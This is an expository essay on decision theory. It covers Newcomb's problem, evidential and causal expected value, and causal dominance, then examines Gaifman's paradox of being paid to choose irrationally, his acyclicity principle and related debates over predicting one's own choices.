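# Decision rules for choices whose payoffs depend on the agent's own rationality

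## Choice, expected value and dominance

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose given what she believes and wants. In ordinary problems, the payoffs don't depend on which choice is rational. An umbrella keeps off the same rain whether or not it was rational to carry it. But philosophers have also constructed problems where the payoffs do depend on this. Suppose someone promises the agent a bonus for acting irrationally. The value of an option then depends on whether it is rational, but the agent needs to know its value to work out whether it is rational. Explaining what goes wrong requires some standard concepts, many of which philosophers refined during a long debate over Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor and two boxes.

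### The parts of a decision problem

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells build a decision problem out of options, outcomes and an agent. The agent chooses exactly one of the options. An outcome specifies everything she cares about in how things turn out. Two functions represent the agent. Her credence function, C, obeys the laws of probability and assigns to each proposition a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which she believes it. Her value function, V, assigns to each outcome a number for how much she wants it.

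Most authors also use states, which are ways the world might be. Exactly one state obtains, and each is compatible with every option. An option and a state together determine the outcome, so a table with options as rows and states as columns can represent the whole problem. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the classic version, took states to be features of the world that the agent cannot control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Other authors allow any exclusive and exhaustive list as the columns, which is convenient but causes a good deal of trouble.

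Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* illustrates expected value with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. An agent gives rain a credence of 0.3. Taking the umbrella is worth 0 to her if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Weighting each value by the credence in its state gives −0.7 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it, so she should take it, even though she thinks a dry day more likely. An expected value is an average and need not match any possible outcome, as −0.7 does not here. Value can also differ from money. Titelbaum's example is a person on a cold night who needs exactly $1 for a bus home, after which more money would buy her no further comfort. She can sensibly prefer a certain dollar to a coin toss for $2.02, although the toss pays $1.01 on average. This difference doesn't affect the problems that follow,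 so a dollar can count as one unit of value.

An option is permissible if rationality allows it, and required if it is the only option that rationality allows. On the usual view, the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected value. If only one option has the highest expected value, it is required. If two options tie for the highest, both are permissible and neither is required. The distinction matters when payoffs depend on it, because an agent facing a tie can win a prize for making a permissible choice but not a prize for making a required one.

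The rational choice can also differ from the one that works out best. Spencer and Wells define the actual value of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. They describe three opaque boxes. The agent knows that the middle box contains $9 and that one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other nothing, but she doesn't know which one has the $10. If she thinks both are equally likely to have it, each outer box has an expected value of $5, and she is rationally required to take the middle box even though she knows that another box holds more. So "irrational" cannot just mean "not the best-paying option", and anyone who offers to pay for irrationality must mean something else by it.

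### Two ways of averaging

Carrying an umbrella neither affects the weather nor gives any evidence about it. In other problems, an option does one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, although the first toss has no influence on the second. This raises the question of whether an agent should weight outcomes by what her choice indicates or by what it would bring about, and each answer has its own formula.

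The evidential expected value of an option a uses ordinary conditional probability:

EEV(a) = Σ C(o | a) × V(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and C(o | a) is the agent's credence in o given that she chooses a. The causal expected value uses her credence in a conditional instead:

CEV(a) = Σ C(a □→ o) × V(o)

Here a □→ o means "if the agent were to choose a, o would result". Spencer and Wells specify that this conditional does not backtrack, so we hold the past fixed and ask what would follow from the choice, without reasoning back to what might have caused it. Evidential decision theorists hold that agents must always maximize EEV, and causal decision theorists hold that they must always maximize CEV.

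The two rules conflict in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this.

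| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works the evidential sum for a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. Given that the agent takes one box, she has credence 0.99 that the million is there:

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

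EEV(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The evidential rule therefore requires her to take one box, and it would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If he is equally accurate about both choices, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever his accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

For the causal sum, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. The predictor has already acted, so nothing she does now would put money in or take it out, and the same p applies to both options:

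CEV(one box) = p × $1,000,000

CEV(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. The causal rule therefore requires her to take both, even if the predictor is perfectly accurate.

The structure of Newcomb's problem also arises without science fiction, when two people who think alike choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate with each other. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Each person's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but has no effect on whether the other does.

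Causal decision theorists have written their formula in several ways. Robert Stalnaker proposed the version with conditionals in a letter of 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. It runs into difficulty when there is no fact about what would have happened, as with a coin that nobody tosses. David Lewis avoided this by moving the causal information into the columns of the table. His columns are dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what she does. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses a formula of this kind:

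CEV(a) = Σ C(K) × V(a and K)

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two of these, one with the million in the box and one without. The formula makes the disagreement easy to locate. For a causal decision theorist each column has a single weight, the same for every row. For an evidential decision theorist the weights change from row to row, because each option is evidence about which column the agent is in.

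None of this settles which rule is right. People who think it rational to take one box normally reject the causal rule, and those who think it rational to take both normally reject the evidential rule, so neither side can convince the other by calculating expected values. Defenders of taking both boxes have therefore looked for an argument that doesn't use expected values.

### Dominance and the Extortionist

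The argument for taking both boxes is that, whatever is in the opaque box, doing so yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. This argument relies on dominance. One option dominates another if there is some list of states in which it has the better outcome in every state. According to the corresponding principle, a dominated option is never permissible.

The principle is false in that form, as both camps agree. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Spencer and Wells make the same point with a case they call the Extortionist, which they adapt from James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and a man she has excellent reason to trust tells her that he will make sure her windshield is unbroken when she returns if she pays him $10, and will smash it if she doesn't. A new windshield costs $1,000.

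| | Windshield unbroken | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Don't pay | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing is $10 better than paying in both columns, so it dominates paying, but she should obviously pay. If she trusts the man completely, paying costs her $10 and refusing costs her $1,000, so she should pay under both the evidential and causal rules.

The mistake is to compare payoffs within a column. The moviegoer cannot choose between −$10 and $0, because paying puts her in the left column and refusing puts her in the right one. Her real alternatives are on the diagonal. Suppose she refuses and returns to a broken windshield. The table lists −$1,010 for paying in the "broken" column, but if she had paid, the windshield would be whole and she would have lost only $10. Dominance compares the options within the actual state, even though a different choice might have led to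 a different state.

### Causal dominance

The repair is to restrict which lists of states count. Spencer and Wells call a state causally act-independent when the agent knows that she has no causal influence over whether it obtains. In symbols, she knows of every option a that the state S obtains if and only if a □→ S. Gibbard and Harper had offered a similar test for a pair of options. As Dorst sets it out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, S is causally independent of the choice between a and b when S would obtain under both options or under neither. Spencer and Wells also require the agent to know this.

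One option causally dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state of some list of causally act-independent states. The Extortionist is no longer a problem, since the moviegoer knows that she can influence what happens to her windshield. The repaired principle should do better because, if the agent's choice makes no difference to the state, the state that actually obtains would have obtained whichever option she took. The actual values of both options are therefore their values in that same state, so an option that is better in every state has the higher actual value. The agent can know this without knowing which state obtains.

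Newcomb's problem passes the test on the columns in the table above, because the agent knows that she cannot affect a prediction made yesterday. It matters that those are the columns. The same problem looks quite different with the states "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong":

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
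| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates the other in this table, but its states are not causally act-independent. Once the prediction is fixed, the agent's choice determines whether it is correct. The table therefore does not count against the causal dominance of taking both boxes, which requires only one list of causally act-independent states on which taking both boxes dominates.

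Spencer and Wells set out the standard argument for taking both boxes with two premises:

- P1. If one option causally dominates another, the dominated option is not permissible.
- P2. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking only the opaque box.
- C. Therefore the agent is required to take both boxes.

Strictly, the premises show only that taking one box is impermissible. The conclusion also requires that rationality permit at least one of the two options, a premise few people would think to question here.

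The argument does not use expected values, but the causal rule implies P1. When the states are causally act-independent, the causal expected value of an option is the weighted average of the payoffs in its row, with the same column weights for every row. An option that is worse than another in every column therefore has a lower average. This means that a counterexample to P1 would also refute the causal rule. Spencer and Wells think there are such counterexamples, and they defend taking both boxes on other grounds. Defenders of one-boxing tend to object more simply that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

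### What a payoff can depend on

Taken literally, that reply misdescribes the predictor. He pays according to which act he expects, regardless of any view he has about whether it is rational. He would pay in the same way if every philosopher agreed that taking one box was rational. He therefore rewards irrational people only if taking one box is irrational.

In the Extortionist, the payoff depends on the act, because paying causes the windshield to survive. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends partly on a prediction of the act, and the act cannot influence that prediction. In the cases this report covers, the payoff depends on whether the act is rational, or on whether the agent has good reasons for it. For example, Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes a trustworthy benefactor who promises to add $100 to whatever a man takes if the man acts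 irrationally.

For the Extortionist and for Newcomb's problem, one can fill in the whole payoff table before asking which option is rational. People who disagree about the answer still agree on every entry. With Gaifman's bonus, one can't fill in the table first, because entering a number for an option requires knowing whether choosing it is rational, and on any rule that compares values, that depends on the numbers in the table.

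It also matters whether the benefactor judges the act or the reasons for it. He might ask whether rationality permits the option to anyone in that position, whatever their reasons, or he might ask how this particular agent came to choose it. Gaifman's definitions are of the second kind. On the stronger of the two, a choice is rational when the agent believes that no alternative would gain him more. Someone who chooses on a whim, without that belief, can then collect the bonus for an act that earns nothing extra for someone who does it for good reasons. An agent does seem to have some influence over whether he chooses for good reasons. It is much less clear that he has any influence over which option is rational. If he has none, a table with a column for each answer to that question would be open to the same reasoning as the table of yesterday's predictions.

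## When someone pays for choosing irrationally

Gaifman calls his case the Irrational Man. Mr. Z. shows Adam two boxes that contain $10 each. Adam can take the left-hand box and get $10, or take both and get $20. Before Adam decides, Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Gaifman stipulates that Adam believes Z. to be serious, well informed, completely trustworthy and a perfect reasoner, which rules out some easy tricks. For example, if Adam had heard about the bonus from someone else and thought Z. did not know this, he could sensibly take one box just to look irrational.

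Without the bonus, Adam should take two boxes, so he might take one box as the irrational choice and hope for $110. But taking one box is rational if he expects $110 from it, so he would lose the bonus. He might then try two boxes as the irrational choice, but he would lose the bonus again, because taking two boxes is rational if he expects $120. Whichever option he takes to get the bonus, he will regret it at once, since the other will then look better. Gaifman thinks it is more accurate to say that Adam is failing to be rational than that he is trying to be irrational and failing, because the rational thing would be to get the $100, and he forfeits it by any choice he makes for that purpose.

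### Two definitions of rationality

Gaifman defines a rational choice in a strong and a weak sense:

- A choice is strongly rational if, for every alternative, the agent believes that it would not gain him more.
- A choice is weakly rational if there is no alternative that the agent believes would gain him more.

The weak and strong definitions of rationality differ when the agent has no opinion. Suppose Adam picks one of two sealed envelopes with no view about which contains more. His choice is weakly rational because he doesn't believe the other envelope is better, but it is not strongly rational because he also doesn't believe the other is no better. Gaifman calls a choice irrational if it fails the weak definition and non-rational if it fails the strong one, so Adam's choice is non-rational but not irrational.

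Z. might have meant either word, but it makes no difference to Adam. If he takes an option because he believes it will earn the bonus, he believes that no alternative would gain him more. His choice is then rational on both definitions, so Z. does not owe him the bonus.

### The comparison with the Liar

Gaifman compares Adam's problem to the Liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. One response is to say that it falls in a gap between truth and falsity. But the paradox returns with what philosophers call the Strengthened Liar, "This sentence is not true". If this sentence is in the gap, then it is not true, which seems to make it true.

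Adam can go through the same two stages. When he finds no way to earn the bonus, he may conclude that "rational" and "irrational", as Z. used them, don't apply to anything he chooses for reasons. He then ignores the promise and takes two boxes, since $20 is more than $10. But if that is the only rational choice, taking one box is irrational and earns $100. So he should take one box, and the original problem returns.

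Gaifman argues that the Strengthened Liar sentence has no truth conditions, because we would have to know its truth value before we could find it. The argument that the sentence is true after all wrongly treats it as an ordinary claim. Similarly, he thinks Z.'s promise gives Adam no condition that he can use in deliberating. Adam can believe that one box is the worse choice, but he cannot infer that taking it would earn him the bonus. So he takes two boxes and gets $20. Gaifman supports this with a general ban on reasons that refer to the choice they are meant to support.

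Gaifman admits that the analogy is imperfect. Nobody can evaluate the Liar sentence, but once Adam has chosen, Z. can check whether he acted irrationally. If Adam picked a box on a whim, he gets the $100 and will probably be surprised. Gaifman compares this to Moore's paradox. Anyone except Moore can coherently assert that there is a finch in the garden and that Moore doesn't believe it. In the same way, everyone except Adam can use Z.'s promise.

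Adam might take a drug that makes him act on impulse, which seems sensible for $100. Parfit (2001) argued, in a discussion of promise-keeping, that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Whether the drug earns Adam the bonus depends on which choice Z. looks at. Gaifman says that someone who decides to go by impulse has already made his choice, and that acting on the impulse only carries it out. If so, Adam's real choice was to take the drug, and he gets no bonus because he made that choice for a good reason. If Z. looks only at what Adam does once the drug has taken effect, Z. may have to pay.

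### The Rational Man

In the companion case, which Gaifman calls the Rational Man, Z. promises the $100 if Adam acts rationally. Adam takes two boxes, expects $120 and gets it. Gaifman points out that the bonus gives Adam no extra reason to take two boxes. If the second box, which contains $10, is hard to open, Adam should not spend more than $10 on opening it. If he pays someone $11 to open it, he acts non-rationally and loses the bonus too. So he is right to expect the $100, but he should decide as he would without it.

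The matching sentence is the Truth Teller, "This sentence is true". We can call it true or false without contradiction, but nothing outside the sentence could determine which it is. Gaifman thinks it lacks truth conditions for the same reason the Liar does.

### Hypothesis tables

Now suppose Z. judges the option Adam takes and not his reasons for taking it, so that acting irrationally means taking an impermissible option. Then Adam's payoffs depend on which options are permissible.

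Let H(a) be the rationality hypothesis that option a is the only rational one. A hypothesis table has the options as rows and these hypotheses as columns. (The label is this report's own, as are the tables and the calculations based on them.) Here is the Irrational Man:

| | H(one): only one box is rational | H(two): only two boxes is rational |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | $110 |
| Take two boxes | $120 | $20 |

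And here is the Rational Man:

| | H(one): only one box is rational | H(two): only two boxes is rational |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $110 | $10 |
| Take two boxes | $20 | $120 |

In each column of the first table, the supposedly rational option pays less than the other. In the second table, it pays more.

On the usual view, the permissible options are exactly the best ones. We can test this by assuming that certain options are permissible, working out what Z. would pay on that assumption, and checking which options come out best. If these are the options we assumed to be permissible, the assumption is consistent with the view. With two options, there are four sets to try, since the permissible options could be the first alone, the second alone, both, or neither.

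| Assumed permissible | Irrational Man: one box / two boxes | Best | Rational Man: one box / two boxes | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one box | $10 / $120 | Two boxes | $110 / $20 | One box |
| Only two boxes | $110 / $20 | One box | $10 / $120 | Two boxes |
| Both options | $10 / $20 | Two boxes | $110 / $120 | Two boxes |
| Neither option | $110 / $120 | Two boxes | $10 / $20 | Two boxes |

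The Irrational Man has no consistent assignment, just as the Liar has no consistent truth value. The Rational Man has two consistent assignments, {one box} and {two boxes}, just as the Truth Teller can consistently be either true or false.

{One box} passes the test in the Rational Man, which is odd because nobody would advise Adam to take one box. But if one box were the only rational option, it would pay $110 and two boxes would pay $20, so it would also be the best option. The bonus is so much larger than the $10 difference between the options that it can make either one the best, depending on which is rational.

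Gaifman's locksmith example shows how weak the consistency test is. The test rejects answers that undermine themselves, but it can't choose between answers that each support themselves. Suppose Adam can open the second box only by paying $11. Under H(two), taking two boxes pays $20 − $11 + $100 = $109, while taking one pays $10. So {two boxes} is still consistent, and it would remain so for any cost below $110. Gaifman reaches the opposite verdict because he compares the options without the bonus, so two boxes pay only $9 and one box pays $10.

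A reward for irrationality does not always create a paradox. If Z. offered only $5, {two boxes} would be consistent, because two boxes would pay $20 and one box $15. The paradox arises only if the bonus is at least $10, the difference between the options' payoffs without it. It also requires those payoffs to differ. If the second box were empty, each option would pay $10, both could be permissible, and Z. would owe nothing.

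### Uncertainty and coin tosses

Adam may not know which hypothesis is true, and one might hope that his uncertainty provides a way out. Let q be his credence in H(two) and 1 − q his credence in H(one), and suppose that the same credences apply to both rows. In the Irrational Man, the expected values are:

One box: (1 − q) × $10 + q × $110 = $10 + $100q

Two boxes: (1 − q) × $120 + q × $20 = $120 − $100q

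If q is below 0.55, taking two boxes has the higher expected value, so it is the only permissible option. But this conclusion is H(two), which Adam considered at most slightly more likely than not. If he becomes certain of it, taking one box looks better. If q is above 0.55, taking one box is the only permissible option, but if Adam becomes certain of that, taking two boxes looks better.

At exactly 0.55, both options are worth $65, so on the usual view both are permissible. But then neither is irrational, no bonus is due, and two boxes pays $20 while the other option pays $10. Adam got the $65 by averaging over two hypotheses that are both false if his conclusion is true.

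Giving Adam some credence that both options are permissible, or that neither is, doesn't help. For the options to tie, the bonus has to make up the $10 difference between them, so his credence that taking one box is irrational must exceed his credence that taking two boxes is irrational by exactly 0.1. Once he notices the tie, he concludes that neither option is irrational, so both credences fall to zero and the tie disappears. He could stop thinking while his credence that taking one box is irrational is 0.55, but he would have a false view of what is permissible, or no view at all.

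Someone suggested to Gaifman that Adam should toss a coin and follow it, since that is the rational thing to do when he can't tell which option is better. Adam would then simply lose the bonus. Gaifman replies that tossing the coin is a third option. If Adam can work out that tossing is rational, he can also work out that it won't earn the bonus, and then taking two boxes is better. With a fair coin, he would be giving up a certain $20 for an average of $15.

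Adding the coin to the table doesn't produce a consistent assignment either. If any option is impermissible, it earns $100 extra and beats every permissible one. If all three are permissible, none earns the bonus and taking two boxes earns the most. If none is permissible, all three earn the bonus and taking two boxes still earns the most.

### Is the offer inconsistent?

Some people told Gaifman that this is a badly specified game, not a paradox. The $100 is part of what would maximize Adam's utility, so the promise seems to imply that he will maximize his utility if and only if he acts so as not to maximize it. That would be like a game that a player wins if and only if he tries not to win.

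Gaifman replies that the implication holds only if Adam can maximize his utility by getting the $100. A rational agent can't, so the promise makes no difference to him, and he maximizes his utility by taking the $20. The promise doesn't disrupt the rest of the problem either, since Adam still has both options and still prefers $100 to $20 and $20 to $10.

The hypothesis table partly supports this reply. Every entry is an ordinary sum of money, and Z. could run the game if he had a settled view about which options are rational. The offer itself is therefore not contradictory, and we get a contradiction only when we add that the permissible options are exactly the best ones, with the bonus included.

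The claim that Adam can't use the promise is harder to assess, because it depends on what Z. pays for. Suppose, as Gaifman holds, that taking two boxes is the only rational choice. If Z. judges Adam's reasons, and Adam takes one box to get the bonus, then he believes he is doing the best thing, so his choice is rational by Gaifman's definitions and he gets $10. But if Z. judges the option itself, taking one box is irrational and Adam gets $110, even if he did it to get the bonus. It is then much less obvious why he should ignore the promise.

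### Being rational and being chosen

Even if taking two boxes is the only rational option, Adam may not take two boxes, because he may choose irrationally. In the Irrational Man, choosing irrationally is worth $100 to him. The two large payoffs in the table are for taking one box when taking two is the rational option, and for taking two when taking one is, so Adam would never get either if he always chose rationally.

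The two suppositions coincide if Adam is certain that exactly one option is permissible and that he will take it. He will then take one box if and only if H(one) is true. The only remaining payoffs in the Irrational Man are $10 for one box and $20 for two, and in the Rational Man they are $110 and $120.

A rule that evaluates an option by supposing that Adam takes it can disagree with a rule that supposes it to be the only rational option. This can happen if Adam doubts his own rationality. Suppose he thinks that whichever option he takes has a 10 percent chance of being irrational. In the Irrational Man, one box is then worth 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $110 = $20 on the supposition that he takes it, but $10 on the supposition that it is the only rational option. The rules can also disagree if both options might be permissible. Even if Adam knew that he would choose rationally, taking one box would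 tell him only that it is permissible, not that it is the only permissible option.

### Dilemmas that have no solution

Gaifman assumes that Adam has a rational option. One could instead accept that Adam faces a genuine dilemma, in which he cannot meet the requirements of rationality.

Graham Priest, a logician who believes that some contradictions are true, argues that rational dilemmas exist. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, cites a 2002 paper of Priest's as an example of work that finds them in Newcomb's problem. According to Field's (2006) review of Priest's later book, *Doubt Truth to Be a Liar*, Priest holds that the agent in Newcomb's problem has two conflicting obligations, one to take a single box and another to take two. He doesn't say that the agent ought to do both at once, which he agrees is impossible.

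Priest's other example in the book is closer to Adam's situation. It is the sentence "It is irrational to believe this sentence." He thinks we both ought to believe it and ought not to. Anyone who believed it would hold a belief they considered irrational, so believing it seems irrational. But that is what the sentence states, so we seem to have proved it, and it is rational to believe what one has proved.

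One could similarly say of the Irrational Man that Adam ought to take one box and also ought to take two. In *Two types of moral dilemmas*, Vallentyne (1989) calls a situation with more than one obligatory action an obligation dilemma, and one with no permissible action a prohibition dilemma. He thinks the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger. A required option is the only permissible one, so if both of Adam's options were required, each would be both permissible and impermissible. Priest might accept this contradiction, but most people would need a different definition of "required" before they could say that Adam ought to do both.

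A prohibition dilemma, the last row of the table of assignments, avoids that contradiction. Neither option is permissible, so Z. has to pay the bonus whatever Adam does, and Adam gets $110 for one box or $120 for two. It is hard to see what could be wrong with taking the $120. Calling it irrational means accepting that an option can be impermissible even when it is the best available and the agent knows it is. This abandons the usual view of permissibility, and it's unclear what would replace it.

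Field also remarks that someone who knows that his obligations contradict each other has learned little about what to do. Adam still has to decide what to do about the boxes. Heinzelmann, in *Rationality is not coherence*, draws a stronger conclusion from a different conflict. One norm requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do, and another requires them to keep their intentions over time, other things being equal. She argues that people sometimes cannot satisfy both, and counts this against the theory that rationality consists in following such norms. One could raise the same objection to any theory that leaves Adam with no rational option.

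There is also disagreement about what would show that a dilemma is real. In *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, Hughes (2021) responds to Daniel Greco by arguing that there are real dilemmas about what to believe. Greco suggests that the mark of a dilemma is an unavoidable residue, such as blame, guilt or remorse that is appropriate whatever the person does, and he thinks that beliefs never leave one. Adam's regret may not be such a residue, though he seems bound to feel it whichever option he takes. He regrets missing $100, which makes sense only if he could have had it. If Gaifman is right that no choice Adam made for good reasons could have earned the bonus, he has nothing to regret when he leaves with $20.

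## Excluding one's own choice from one's reasons

Gaifman tells Adam to forget the bonus and take the $20 because of a general rule he calls the acyclicity principle. It applies to statements of the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A is something the agent can bring about and R is enough to justify doing it. R may refer to A but not, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A. For example, someone may take an umbrella because it will keep her dry, but not because she will then have chosen it. If she has several options, her reasons may mention any of them, but not her choosing among them unless she could restate the reasons without mentioning that choice.

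Gaifman thinks the principle would be right even if there were no paradoxes. Suppose Z. offers someone $100 for making A true, which gives him an ordinary reason to do it. Now suppose Z. instead offers $100 for *choosing* to make A true, and has a device that can tell whether the person really intends it. Without the device, he could make A true and pretend to intend it. With the device, he would have to form an intention in order to have it, and Gaifman thinks it is incoherent to try, since we can bring about A but not our own reasons for it.

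Signals to other people are the one exception. A man drives to the airport to meet a friend who doesn't need his help, because he wants her to know that he chose to come. His choice appears in his reasons, but only as something for her to believe. The exception also explains why, if Z. didn't know that Adam had heard about the bonus, Adam could sensibly take one box to look irrational.

### The bonus offers

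In the Irrational Man, Adam's reason for taking two boxes is that $20 is better than $10, which refers only to the boxes. His reason for taking one box is that if he takes two because they contain more, he chooses rationally and loses a bonus he could have had by taking one. He can't state this reason without referring to his own choosing, so the principle excludes it. Nothing else favors one box, so he takes two.

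In the Rational Man, the bonus likewise doesn't count among Adam's reasons, although here it favors the option he would take anyway. He should therefore pay at most $10 to have the second box opened, because without the bonus he can gain only the money inside.

Gaifman also claims that Adam would forfeit the bonus by paying a locksmith $11, which seems to conflict with his definitions of rationality. If Adam is convinced that taking two boxes is the only rational choice even at that price, he believes that no alternative would gain him more. That makes his choice strongly rational, so Z. should pay the bonus. Gaifman could reply that a belief counts only if the agent has admissible reasons for it. But then if Adam takes one box in the Irrational Man to get the bonus, his reason is also inadmissible. The only belief that counts would be that two boxes pay more, so his choice would be irrational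 and he would leave with $110. Gaifman therefore has to treat a choice made to get the bonus as rational in the Irrational Man but non-rational in the locksmith example.

### Cassandra's paradox

Gaifman also applies the principle to a case in which nobody pays for rationality. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting how people behave, warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise. Cassandra also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears about this prediction.

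Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's, and gives Cassandra a weight that depends on her record. Not lending is worth 0 to her. For the loan, Gaifman supplies these numbers:

| If Eve lends | Value to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability | Mixture, Cassandra's weight 0.8 | Mixture, Cassandra's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
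| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| The money is lost | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| **Expected value of lending** | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | +0.36 |

Cassandra starts with a weight of 0.8, so lending is worth 0.30 × 13 + 0.28 × 7 − 0.42 × 16 = −0.86, and Eve should refuse. But if Eve refuses, Cassandra's prediction that she would lend was wrong, so Cassandra's weight falls to 0.7 and lending is now worth +0.36. If Eve lends, the prediction was right, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and lending looks even worse, so Eve will regret either choice.

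The circle depends on the numbers. Lending breaks even when Cassandra's weight is about 0.73, so if one failed prediction lowered it only to 0.75, Eve could refuse without regret. A simpler method can also produce the circle. Gaifman describes another Eve, who follows any expert with at least five predictions and a success rate of at least 80 percent, and otherwise follows her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, the record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 percent, and Cassandra no longer counts as an expert, so Eve should have lent. If Eve lends, it becomes eight out of nine, or 89 percent, and Cassandra still counts as an expert, so Eve should have followed her and refused.

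Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't use Cassandra's advice to make a choice and also use that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. She should judge Cassandra by her record so far, which means refusing the loan. The failed prediction will count the next time she consults Cassandra. This gives Eve a definite answer, but Gaifman's claim that she has no reason for regret is less clearly right, because the failed prediction is real evidence about Cassandra and Eve could foresee it.

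### Predicting one's own choice

Cassandra's second prediction forecasts Eve's choice, and Gaifman thinks no such forecast can be among an agent's reasons. Any informative estimate of how likely Eve is to choose A refers to her choosing A, so she breaks the principle if she reasons from that estimate.

Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends his long-held view that an agent cannot coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what she will do. If she knew what she would choose, she would have nothing left to deliberate about. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) discusses a stricter principle he proposed in 1977, "no probabilities for acts", which excludes even uncertain predictions of the agent's choice from a model of her decision.

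People do seem to predict their own choices. Someone with a job offer, for example, may think he will probably accept it. Gaifman says that this person has in effect handed the decision to a partner who acts on inclination and whose habits he knows. Gaifman also does not object to an agent who is slowly calculating which option has the highest value and hears from a quicker friend, "I know you'll choose A." She can take A at once, because she had already chosen whichever option the calculation favored.

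The ban also covers beliefs that aren't obviously predictions. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is 80 percent confident that the opaque box contains the million, and thinks there is only a 1 percent chance of this if she takes both boxes. She must then be at least 79 percent confident that she will take one box, or the million could not be so likely overall. The general formula, for a choice X and an event Y, is:

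P(X) ≥ P(Y) − P(Y | not X)

Gaifman therefore requires an agent's choices to be probabilistically independent of any event on which she thinks they have no bearing. He still takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor has already acted, because he thinks that an agent who has repeatedly seen one-boxers get rich can't claim that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. So the principle doesn't settle the problem. The agent first has to decide what her choice has a bearing on, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that.

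Gaifman uses the principle against Douglas Hofstadter's argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter reasons that two rational players in the same position will choose alike, so each should cooperate. This argument refers to how the players choose, and also undermines itself, because a player who concludes that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) critically examines two standard arguments against assigning any probability to one's own options. The first assumes that a person's degree of belief must show up in the odds at which she would bet. Suppose a diner slightly prefers soup, and someone offers her a bet that wins her $20 if she orders salad. She can accept the bet and order the salad whether she stakes $1 or $100, so we can't infer from her willingness to bet how likely she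 thought she was to order salad. The second argument is that such probabilities would be useless for choosing.

In a reply that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes, Joyce grants much of the second argument, agreeing that it is always a fallacy to argue that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But his formula for expected value doesn't use the probability of the act, so an agent can have a view about what she will do without committing the fallacy. This seems right, and it is compatible with Gaifman's principle, which restricts her reasons and not everything she believes. Gaifman calls probabilities for choices harmless as long as they don't affect the deliberation.

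Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the ban altogether. One of his concerns is that it leaves gaps in an agent's credences every time she deliberates. The probability of an outcome given an act is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. Hájek warns that acts without probabilities threaten this definition and several other foundations of probability theory. Spohn's models avoid the problem with the definition by starting with a separate set of probabilities for each act, so no division is needed.

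Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words. If having a credence means being disposed to bet in a certain way, the ban on credences about one's own choice holds, but we can easily extend the notion of credence so that the ban fails. They think Joyce in effect accepts the same principle under another name. That may reconcile the two sides about ordinary problems, but it doesn't tell Adam what to do. Joyce's formula keeps the probability of the act out of the calculation but takes the payoffs as given, and Adam's payoffs depend on whether he chooses rationally. Some rules for such cases also need the agent to have credences about her own choice, so their proponents can't accept the ban in its strict form.

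### Spohn's later theory and the toxin puzzle

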